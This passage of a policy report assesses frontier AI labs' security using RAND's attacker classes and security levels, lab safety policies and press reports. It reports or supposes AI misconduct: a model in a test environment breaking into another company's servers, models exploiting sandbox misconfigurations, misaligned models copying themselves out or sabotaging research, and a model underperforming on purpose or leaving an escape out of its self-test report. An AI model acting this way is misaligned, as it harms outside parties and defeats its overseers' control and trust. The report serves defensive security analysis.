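| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency can run operations in more than one class. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they save OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A lab may therefore go from facing OC4 operations to facing OC5 operations because its newest model is worth more to the same agency.

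OC3 includes both criminal syndicates, which have money and skill but start outside the lab, and disgruntled researchers, who may have neither but already have access. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only in part. Because insiders are in OC3, SL2 offers no assurance against a lab's own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

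RAND also claims less for SL5, the highest level. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant to address, or most of their operations. At SL5, someone could "plausibly" claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

A lab that deserves its grade can still suffer a theft, because it may face many attempts. If it has a 95% chance of stopping each of 20 independent operations, its chance of stopping all of them is about 36%.

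### From attacks to controls

To decide which controls each level needs, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, the different ways in which an attacker might get closer to the weights. They fall into nine families:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- exploiting features peculiar to AI systems
- gaining unusual access to data or networks
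- gaining physical access to equipment
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, planting or pressuring people.

RAND included an attack vector if there was evidence that it had been used in real attacks, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

Experts then judged how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. A defence normally starts at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. If an attack scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 3 for OC3, the defence against it starts at SL3 and is also included in SL4 and SL5. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a lab that has prepared only for criminals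 and insiders may have no defence against them.

RAND started from this rule, then revised the lists in repeated consultations, partly to add overlapping defences in case one fails. The resulting benchmark for each level is a set of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for that level. Each benchmark includes everything from the levels below it.

| Level | Some of the controls that enter here | Outside yardsticks that RAND uses | Independent security layers |
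|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor login; only the access each account needs; access logs | Zero-trust stage "Traditional" | No number given |
| SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; mandatory outside reviews | Zero-trust stage "Initial"; NIST's rules for secure software development | No number given |
| SL3 | A restricted interface to the weights; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme | Zero-trust stage "Advanced"; NIST SP 800-171, for contractors with sensitive government data | 2 |
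| SL4 | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; occasional integrity tests for staff | Zero-trust stage "Optimal"; FedRAMP High, for US government cloud services | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information | 8 |

RAND's benchmarks include outside standards for compliance and maturity. One is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's four-stage maturity model for zero trust, a way of designing networks so that no user or device is trusted merely for being inside. RAND asks for a higher stage at each level up to SL4. But a lab can't reach SL3 just by meeting these outside standards. RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it accepts that a lab may achieve the same protection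 by other means. A lab that consistently falls short of a benchmark is more worrying than one that has replaced a single measure with something equally good.

Many of the higher-level controls take advantage of the size of the weights, which RAND put in the terabytes for frontier models in 2024. If hardware limits the storage system's output to one megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives the lab time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought them very useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work.

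### How certain the levels are

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 who worked at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, six national security officials, six people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. The group knew the labs' systems well, but more than half worked or had worked at the organisations that would pay for the controls.

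Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls its scores a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It also held workshops where experts could challenge one another, and it rejected claims contradicted by documented attacks.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed over details at SL3 and over what was possible at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. An SL4 grade therefore depends much more on which expert one asks than an SL2 grade does.

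RAND thought its assessment might underestimate the threat. Public cases are only a fraction of real attacks, especially for state operations, and spies can go undetected for years. Capable states probably also have methods outside experts don't know about.

Another reason is that AI has advanced since RAND set its scores in 2024, when models could not yet find new vulnerabilities in hardened software within hours. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on the RAND study, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable.

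RAND defined its classes by comparison with human teams, so an amateur whose AI agent does a professional's work is running an OC2 operation. SL2 still means protection against OC2, but more people can now attack at that level. Some attacks that the experts considered infeasible for a class may also be feasible now. A lab that has kept the same controls since 2024 may therefore deserve a lower grade today.

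### Research insights

RAND's weight levels don't cover a lab's training methods and design know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker. Each insight level adds measures to the corresponding weight level. They identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine families, taking 38 from RAND's framework and adding six that matter mainly because people can communicate an insight, such as the risk from former employees.

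Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across people and documents and are often short. The hardware limit that would delay a thief of the weights for 23 days does not protect a secret that fits in a paragraph. Outsiders can also sometimes infer a method from a model's behaviour.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, even the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design that most language models use, was compact enough to leak this way. A lab that protects only its largest and most complicated systems could therefore leave its best ideas exposed.

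The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that nobody can reach all of it. At ISL2, the lab informally limits sensitive work to the teams that need it. ISL3 requires formal compartments, with lists of authorised people and technical controls on access. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so even an employee working for a foreign state should be able to reach only one. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

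These measures interfere with research, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. They also affect private life. ISL4 sets strict rules on international travel, requires staff to report certain relationships and allows remote work only from approved locations. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected insights and includes on-site living quarters among its measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights.

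There is less evidence behind the insight levels than behind the weight levels. Twenty experts took part in the workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the results fourteen months later. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether shielded rooms and similar physical measures were worth the cost, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. Each group may have been judging by the attackers it knew, and much of the evidence about state operations is secret.

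### The SL5 Standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, wants to make it an option for US labs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out the task force's first detailed requirements in a preliminary draft, version 0.1.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US government agencies and other high-security organisations use. An overlay keeps the catalogue's controls and adds instructions for a particular purpose. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation decide which actions. Thiergart and colleagues direct labs to focus this requirement on operations involving their most sensitive models and the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations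 on the weights, one of the two approvers must hold the highest of five internal clearances. NIST is separately developing its own SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems.

The task force aims to have labs ready for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to activate it within six months of deciding to. These are targets for being able to use SL5, and a lab could meet them without ever switching it on. The first version concentrates on what a lab can't arrange in six months:

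- **Facilities.** Sensitive systems sit in hardened zones based on the US standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The zones generally have no windows, and they have shielding against stray signals and no wireless devices. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.
- **Hardware.** AI chips have to protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the chip itself. Current commercial chips fall short of this, and new security features take years to develop, so labs need to involve chip makers early.
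- **Workforce.** Staff undergo deeper vetting and closer monitoring as their access grows. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough, or whether labs will need the government's help.

Some requirements may conflict with how labs train models. The draft requires systems with direct access to weights to sit in enclaves, each within one facility. Any transfer above a set bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites impossible and list it as an open question.

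Version 0.1 leaves most ordinary high-security controls to later revisions, so a lab that met every requirement in it would still not have reached SL5. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, which should make it more practical, but it doesn't provide for an independent examiner. Instead, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits each facility, which is weaker evidence of security than accreditation by outsiders.

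### A certified lab with one forgotten account

A lab can have an ISO 27001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 Type II report and still leave its model weights exposed. Suppose one of its 2,000 user accounts belongs to a contractor who repaired a storage system last spring. An engineer gave the account administrator rights for a weekend and forgot to remove them, so anyone who logs in to it can still copy the weights.

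The lab's compliance grade may not change. If an auditor checks 25 accounts at random, the chance of picking this one is 1.25%. An auditor who did find it would probably record an exception, and the lab would fix the problem and keep its certificate.

A maturity assessment might not change either. A lab at NIST's Repeatable tier would probably review access rights on a schedule and find the account eventually. Until then, the tier would still correctly describe how the lab usually works, even though that one account could be enough for a thief.

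The account could determine the lab's grade for resistance. RAND warns that heavy investment against one family of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. If the contractor's password is enough to copy the weights, the lab can resist only attackers who can't get the password. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed credentials and misconfigurations as feasible routes for every class of attacker, even amateurs. Depending on how well the contractor protects the password, a lab with excellent controls everywhere else may not even reach SL1, and an average across all its controls would hide this.

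The same mistake would do less damage at a lab that had properly reached SL3. The account would have to go through an interface designed to prevent copying, sensitive actions would need a second person's approval, and a second, independent layer of security would still be in place if the first failed. These controls would also help if the contractor decided to steal, a case that SL2 doesn't cover. Assessors therefore learn more by asking what happens after one control fails than by counting the controls.

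The lab's grades also depend on what the account can reach. If it gave access only to a folder of research notes, the lab could keep its grade for protecting weights but lose its grade for protecting insights.

### A lab with secure weights and loose agents

Suppose a lab has reached SL4 for its weights. It keeps them in isolated storage, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. In another part of the network, the lab tests a new model's hacking skill with the safeguards off. Someone has left the test environment connected to the internet, and the model breaks into another company's servers.

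The SL4 grade can still be correct, because no weights have left the lab. RAND's levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not harm to outsiders from a model running on the lab's own machines. Some of the protection also works against an agent, since a limit on outgoing data slows an agent that tries to copy the weights just as it slows a human thief. But an agent can do serious damage elsewhere without moving the weights.

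AI agents don't fit RAND's attacker classes well. RAND assumes that insiders have a lot of access but much less expertise and fewer resources than a criminal syndicate. An internal agent can have both an insider's access and the skill to find zero-days, which GPT-6 Astra found in software like OpenAI's own. A defence that relies on insiders being poor hackers may fail against such an agent.

Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, as a distinct form of insider threat. They argue that defences against states already protect against much of this threat. Version 0.1 of their draft has agents run experiments in confined environments with limited privileges, away from the enclaves that hold the model weights. But it contains no measures specifically for misaligned AI. The task force will probably address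 this gap in later revisions.

*Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, gives more direct advice. It covers tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or run with reduced safeguards. The directorate recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its permissions, issuing credentials that expire quickly and practising an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards for containment. A lab that followed this advice would be much less likely to repeat the accident, but the guidance has no levels, so the lab would have no containment grade to publish beside its SL4. The guidance also excludes production environments, so it doesn't cover the agents a lab uses for everyday work.

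## What would count as a gap

A cyber time horizon is a length of time and a security level is a grade from SL1 to SL5, so nobody can subtract one from the other. If a lab's best model has a horizon of 16 minutes and the lab has reached SL3, those two facts alone don't show whether the lab's security is good enough.

Tracking both over time doesn't make them comparable. A 90-minute horizon is six times as long as a 15-minute one, but security levels are only ranked. SL4 is stronger than SL2, though not necessarily twice as strong. Suppose that in a year a lab's best model goes from a 16-minute horizon to a 94-minute one, while the lab goes from SL2 to SL3. No calculation can show which moved further. On a chart of skill and security, the distance between the two lines would depend on how the axes were scaled.

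An assessor therefore has to put skill and security in common terms before calling anything a gap. There are three ways to do this, and they can give different results for the same lab. The attacker comparison sets the attackers the lab can stop against those likely to come. The requirement comparison sets the lab's security against what a policy, standard or law requires for a model like the one it holds. In a self-test, the lab has its own models attack its defences and sees how far they get.

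### The attacker comparison

This comparison uses RAND's classes of attacker as its unit. The assessor estimates the highest class of operation that the lab can probably stop and the highest class likely to target it. A lab at SL3 that should expect an OC4 operation is one class short.

The size of "one class" varies. By RAND's approximate budgets, an attacker at the top of OC4 has ten times as much money as one at the top of OC3, but an OC5 attacker has a hundred times as much as an OC4 one. RAND also describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so one lab may stop many of the weaker OC4 operations while another with the same grade barely copes with the strongest OC3 ones.

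Of the three methods, the attacker comparison comes closest to measuring what the public has at stake, which is whether someone will steal the model. It doesn't depend on what the lab has promised, and it covers both ways AI makes outsiders more dangerous, by giving them more to steal and better tools to steal it with.

The main weakness of the comparison is that both sides are estimates. RAND's experts disagreed about what an SL4 lab could stop, and states don't publish their lists of targets. When Anthropic concluded in 2026 that Mythos would interest well-resourced attackers, it relied on people who knew the model well, but it didn't specify a class of attacker or estimate how many operations to expect.

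Attackers' motives for stealing a model are also debatable. The leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, so a criminal who wants one model for one purpose could avoid the trouble of theft by waiting for a free model of similar skill. This reasoning applies poorly to an intelligence service, because an operation that takes two years to prepare is aimed at lasting access to the lab and whatever models it holds by then.

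A comparison of classes also ignores how often attacks come. A lab with a 95% chance of stopping each operation has a 36% chance of stopping all of 20 operations. If AI agents let the same attackers run 40 with the same staff, that chance falls to 13%, so theft becomes much more likely even though the attackers' class and the lab's grade haven't changed.

### Placing a model on RAND's scale

Models have no attacker classes of their own, which makes the attacker comparison much harder. If they did, someone could rate a new model "OC3" and conclude that any lab within its reach needs SL3. The idea is appealing because RAND describes its classes partly by people and working time, and testers also measure models in human working time.

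The conversion breaks down because the same family of models looks like an amateur by one of RAND's yardsticks and like an elite team by another. One professional working for three weeks puts in about 120 hours, ten working for three months about 5,000, and 100 people working for a year about 200,000. The longest task in the AI Security Institute's narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, and its range The Last Ones takes about 20, so measured in hours, those tests cover only the few days of work that define OC1. GPT-6 Astra belongs far higher when judged by skill, since most lone professionals could not break out of a browser's protections. As for money, the fastest solution of the range Zero Energy cost about $50, so an OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for 20 attempts at that price.

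The yardsticks disagree because attacker classes group hacking expertise with money, staff, equipment and time, which expert hackers usually also had. A model supplies expertise and labour cheaply and in many copies, but not the other resources. It has no employee inside the target company and can't walk into a data centre. It can write a convincing message to a lab's engineer, but somebody else has to meet the engineer, pay them or threaten their family. Of RAND's nine families of attack, the published cyber tests mostly cover those that involve software, credentials and networks. None of the tests described so far involves a model gaining physical access to equipment or recruiting a member of staff.

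Patience is harder to judge. An intelligence service may keep hidden access to a network for years and use it once. Tests of avoiding detection are relevant to this ability, and they are the tests on which Astra did no better than its predecessor. But an intelligence service using the model would already have this patience, so the model's lack of it matters mainly when the user is an amateur.

RAND classifies operations, and a model is only one part of an operation, so it makes more sense to ask what each kind of attacker used to lack and whether a model supplies it. A criminal group that had money but no one who could find zero-days can now use a model instead, and may be able to run operations that RAND would have placed a class higher. A hobbyist gains even more skill but still has no insider and no way into the building. A leading intelligence agency gains more in how often it can operate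 than in what it can do. Giving each combination of attacker and model a single class would hide how uneven its strengths are.

Published comparisons cover parts of the mapping. The AI Security Institute compares models with individual people, using four levels of task difficulty that run from technical non-expert to expert. This scale doesn't cover the teams of ten or a hundred people that make up RAND's higher classes.

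Anthropic's account of the attackers it disrupted up to August 2026 covers whole campaigns, some of which the company estimated would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) puts this more strongly, but "state-level" is a looser term than OC4. The campaigns are good evidence that a few people can now do the work of many, but not that those people had $10 million, a year to spend on one target, or help from a government's spies.

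Labs' own danger thresholds describe hacking skill by its consequences. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, finds that thresholds set by the Forum's members commonly describe a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or one that can complete an attack from start to finish without human help. The members' frameworks generally don't cover what a model adds to highly skilled, well-funded attackers. The Forum suggests that such attackers may gain less from the tools at first, but notes that they could do the most harm. The thresholds are therefore more informative about the bottom of RAND's scale than about the top, which SL4 and SL5 cover.

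Meta's first cyber threshold comes nearest to a shared unit, because it defines skill by the defences that the skill overcomes. A model crosses it if it can break into a corporate-scale network protected by best practice, such as fully updated software and multi-factor login, with the attack automated from end to end. If a lab's own network is protected no better than that, a model over the threshold could by definition break into it. But the Frontier Model Forum says there is limited agreement about what "best practice" or "state of the art" security means.

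None of these comparisons assigns a model to one of RAND's classes. The attacker comparison can't yet turn a benchmark score into a required security level, though it can still support a statement such as "this lab is protected against criminals but not against a determined state".

### The requirement comparison

The requirement comparison measures the security a lab appears to have (the reached level) against the security some rule demands (the required level). It doesn't depend on guesses about what foreign spies plan to do. If the rule is specific, an outsider can check whether a lab meets it, and a lab that falls short has missed a target, broken a promise or violated a law. But as RAND pointed out in 2024, policies that tie safety requirements to a model's capabilities only work if people inside and outside the lab share an understanding of how its measures translate into actual security.

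When a model gets better at hacking, a rule may require stronger protection of the weights, or it may only restrict use, through filters, checks on customers or a later release. The difference matters because restrictions on use reduce the harm that customers can do but have little effect on a thief, since even an unreleased model is on the lab's servers.

The best-known delays of 2026 were restrictions on use. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for the company's newest model. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company had found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect forbidden requests, were not yet good enough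 for more capable models. Anthropic also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. The limit on employees reduces the danger from the lab's own agents, but neither it nor the delay makes the weights harder to copy.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic based the first version of its catastrophic risk policy, published in September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would apply a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This kind of rule suits the requirement comparison because it has a trigger, a standard and a consequence.

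The ASL-3 standard combined filters against misuse with better security for model weights, intended to give high protection against theft by most attackers. In October 2024, Anthropic listed the security controls it planned in a non-binding description that is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). For example, staff would get only temporary access to weights, and would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The company would also plant fake weights to reveal intruders.

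One contributor to the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noticed that the 2023 policy used the term "containment", which was meant to include the risk of a model copying itself out, while the 2024 policy referred only to security.

Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied it. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The company was concerned about help with chemical and biological weapons. It reasoned that this danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of a theft hardly changed it. This argument is coherent for biological weapons but applies poorly to hacking skill, because one foreign agency with one stolen copy could do a great deal of damage.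 Since RAND puts insiders in OC3, the narrowed standard also requires less than SL3.

Version 3, from February 2026, split the measures for each threshold into two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other covers what it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change: models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might find the highest levels of protection impossible. On the last point, it cited RAND's view that SL5 was not currently possible. This point has some merit, since a lab that promises the impossible will eventually have to break its promise or stop work. But the change also removed the strictest requirements from the list that outsiders can hold the company to.

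Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research, especially AI research. None covers offensive cyber skill, so a jump in a model's hacking ability does not by itself require Anthropic to protect its model weights better.

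Anthropic recommends that the industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at the thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated research. Its own plan is less demanding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, whatever its competitors do, Anthropic plans to have at least ASL-3 protection at the chemical and biological thresholds and to work towards its published goals at the automated-research threshold.

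Even the SL4 recommendation does not set fixed requirements. Anthropic has stopped listing required controls for future capability levels because it found the lists too rigid, and now asks a developer to make a strong argument that theft of its model weights won't enable a catastrophe. How strong the security must be depends on the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If two countries joined such a regime, labs in each would no longer have to defend their weights against the other's government, and the required level could fall even if the models stayed the same.

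Hacking skill affects the policy indirectly, because a model that can break out of its environment is harder to defend under the threshold for misaligned systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security specialist's reading of the regular report that the policy requires, finds that cyber has no chapter or rating of its own but is still the largest cause of change in the document, including in its appendix on weight security. So Anthropic's security staff do respond to cyber skill in practice, but without a threshold for it, outsiders have no written requirement to measure that response against.

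### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls at a High standard, as well as safeguards against misuse, for any model that reaches "High" cyber capability. OpenAI explained in December 2025 that High covers models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. From then on, OpenAI planned for each new model as if it could reach that level. This is sensible, since improving security takes longer than running a test.

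OpenAI describes its High security standard as a set of practices, such as layered defences, strict access management and independent audits, rather than by the class of attacker it should stop. A lab could follow every practice without anyone knowing whether it would resist an OC4 operation. For "Critical" models, the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked out which safeguards and security controls would be enough. OpenAI therefore needed to have either worked that out or changed the rule by the time it classified Astra as Critical in 2026.

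Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states its security recommendations in RAND's terms, so it is the easiest lab policy to compare with the security level a lab has reached. The September 2025 version recommends about SL2 for a model that crosses its cyber threshold, meaning one that helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. SL2 offers no assurance against criminal syndicates or the lab's own staff. For a model that could automate AI research, the framework recommends about SL4. Google DeepMind and Anthropic thus agree that models able to automate research need much stronger protection than models with hacking skill.

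Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, each signatory defines a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also take account of what the company's models can do now and are expected to do. Every signatory must assess the risk of cyber offence, but the Code doesn't tie any particular level of protection to a cyber score.

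Unusually, the Code treats models as possible insiders. Its measures against insider threats also address a model that copies itself out or sabotages the company. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than some model whose weights are already public, because guarding it does little good when anyone can download a better one.

| Text | Threshold for cyber skill | Effect on the required protection of weights |
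|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None | None directly; about SL4 recommended to the industry for two other thresholds |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High and Critical | High security standard at High; a halt at Critical until a standard exists |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Cyber uplift level 1 | About SL2 |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | None, though cyber offence is a listed risk | The company sets its own goal in light of its models' abilities |

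### Low and moving requirements

A lab that satisfies all these texts could still be an easy target. A result of "no gap" only means that the lab's security level is at least as high as the rule requires, and the rule may require little. For example, a lab could meet Google DeepMind's recommendation of SL2 for a cyber-capable model and still lose the model's weights to a criminal group.

The labs also write most of the rules themselves, so they can close a gap by changing a rule. When Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 in 2025, the standard became easier to meet without any improvement in security. The company may have had good reasons, and it keeps a public log of such changes, which helps outsiders. Still, anyone who compares a lab with its requirements over several years has to check which version applied when. OpenAI's 2025 framework also let the company relax its requirements, under certain conditions,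 if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

When a threshold triggers a recommendation of SL4, the recommendation can depend on a difference that no one can measure with confidence. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR calculated from the unredacted August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

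### Testing a lab's defences with its own models

A self-test avoids the conversion problem and doesn't depend on the quality of the rules. The lab has a capable model attack its defences and sees whether the model gets through. The test runs on the lab's real systems, so it includes accidental mistakes that a simulated range doesn't reproduce. The lab can also use a better model than most attackers have, and give it source code and documentation that an outsider would first have to steal.

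Labs generally disclose few details of this practice. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its training and evaluation sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. Before outside evaluators test a pre-release model with reduced safeguards, Anthropic now also asks them to have the model examine its sandbox's configuration and then try to escape under close human supervision and without internet access. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench comes close to a self-test, but its targets only resemble the company's internal systems.

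Anthropic also searched records of its recent internal evaluations, in which the models mostly had other tasks, for signs that they had left their sandboxes. In evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, the company found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. These findings suggest that the boundary held but that people sometimes configured the sandbox incorrectly.

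A successful break-in proves that there was a hole, but a clean result proves much less, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping in any single run. A lab that tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no escape. If it then uses the same sandbox for 5,000 ordinary runs, the chance of at least one escape is over 99%. At 95% confidence, 100 clean attempts only rule out an escape rate above about 3%. Even that bound is too optimistic, because it assumes the attempts are independent, and a model that overlooks a flaw once is likely to overlook it again. Anthropic similarly advises its partners to test sandboxes at length because they may run an evaluation hundreds or thousands of times.

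Clean results also go out of date. Astra compromised at least nine of the Sandbox Bench targets that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to compromise, although nobody had weakened them between the tests.

The lab also has to trust the model to try hard and report honestly. A misaligned model might find a way to escape and omit it from its report, and OpenAI's experiment with Astra showed that a monitor can miss most deliberate underperformance. There is no evidence that a model has done this in a self-test, but a self-test would be a poor way to detect it.

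Finally, a self-test covers only what the lab chooses to test. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was probing its own sandboxes while an outside evaluator's environment was open to the internet. Having a model attack a sandbox also doesn't test whether an employee would sell the weights. Human testers can try more of these routes. OpenAI works with outside red teams that try to get past all its safeguards, as a determined and well-funded adversary might.

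A lab tests its own security to find flaws and repair them, so finding many isn't necessarily a bad sign. Ranking labs by the number of flaws they report would reward the ones that searched least. Readers learn more from how many attempts a lab made, which model it used, which systems it targeted, and whether a second layer of defense held when the first one failed.

### Anthropic in 2026 as an example

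In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. On the attacker comparison, this amounts to admitting that a gap existed, or at least that one was opening. Well-resourced attackers now had a reason to target the company, and it was using autonomous agents on a scale that its older access controls and monitoring weren't built for. The admission is credible because Anthropic took engineers off product work to act on it.

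The same lab may have had no gap that month if its security is compared with what its own plan required. Anthropic's plan called for ASL-3 protection, which the company had applied since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state, and the policy had no capability threshold for cyber. The improvement in hacking skill that alarmed the security team therefore did not change the written requirement. If the ASL-3 measures were in place, as the company says, Anthropic could truthfully have reported both that it met its standard and that its defences were falling behind.

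The self-test results were mixed. The search of evaluation records found misconfigurations but no broken sandbox boundary, and it did not cover the open environment that led to the July incidents.

In November, it became unclear which required security level Anthropic should be compared against. On November 10, the company stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, which Zinner quotes, that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but they lead to different required levels. A reader who goes by the newest model would find no change, while one who goes by the filing would turn to either the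 SL4 recommendation or the company's own plan, depending on which of the two lists they treat as the requirement.

Anthropic has promised that its Risk Reports will address any gap between its security and its recommendations to the industry. Its own plan is harder to check, because the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap aims only for a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, and parts of the public version are redacted. Anthropic also says it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It considers fully automated or dramatically faster research plausible from early 2027 and expects to complete most of the Roadmap's goals by then. The filing came three weeks after the October update and almost eight months before the deadline for the security improvements. Anthropic could therefore be on schedule while still below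 the level of security it recommends to the rest of the industry.

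## What is publicly known about the labs' current security

The most direct public evidence of how well frontier labs protect their model weights is a *Financial Times* report from 4 December 2026. It said that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels. A lab at SL3 should be able to stop most criminal groups but not a capable foreign intelligence service. Nobody has published the reviews, so outsiders have to check the claim against the labs' own writing and statements by people who know their security. These sources largely agree that the labs could not reliably stop a determined state, but they contain much less information about which protections are missing.

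### The Financial Times report

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the newspaper got the grades from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Faisal also reports that Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered requests for comment.

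Anthropic's objection is reasonable. An outside reviewer can read a lab's policies, talk to current and former staff and examine its internet-facing systems, but only someone with inside access can check whether the second person who approves access to the weights ever refuses, or find a contractor's forgotten administrator account. The grades could therefore be too low if the labs keep strong controls secret, or too high if they have weaknesses that outsiders can't see. The news accounts don't make clear what RAND relied on. In Faisal's account, Anthropic objected to the method but didn't claim a higher level.

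Other outlets repeated the story within two days, but they add no evidence because they all depend on the same report. Their wording also differs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) places both labs "at or just below" level three, and the Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) places them at level three or slightly below it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "at or below" in the article but "below" in its summary.

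The difference between "at" and "below" matters because, strictly speaking, a lab that lacks part of SL3 has reached only SL2. But a lab just below SL3 may still resist most of what SL3 covers. How much weaker it is depends on what it lacks.

The news accounts also describe level three as enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. They don't mention insiders, whom RAND's SL3 also covers. A lab could be good at stopping criminals and still fall short of SL3 because it isn't protected well enough against its own staff.

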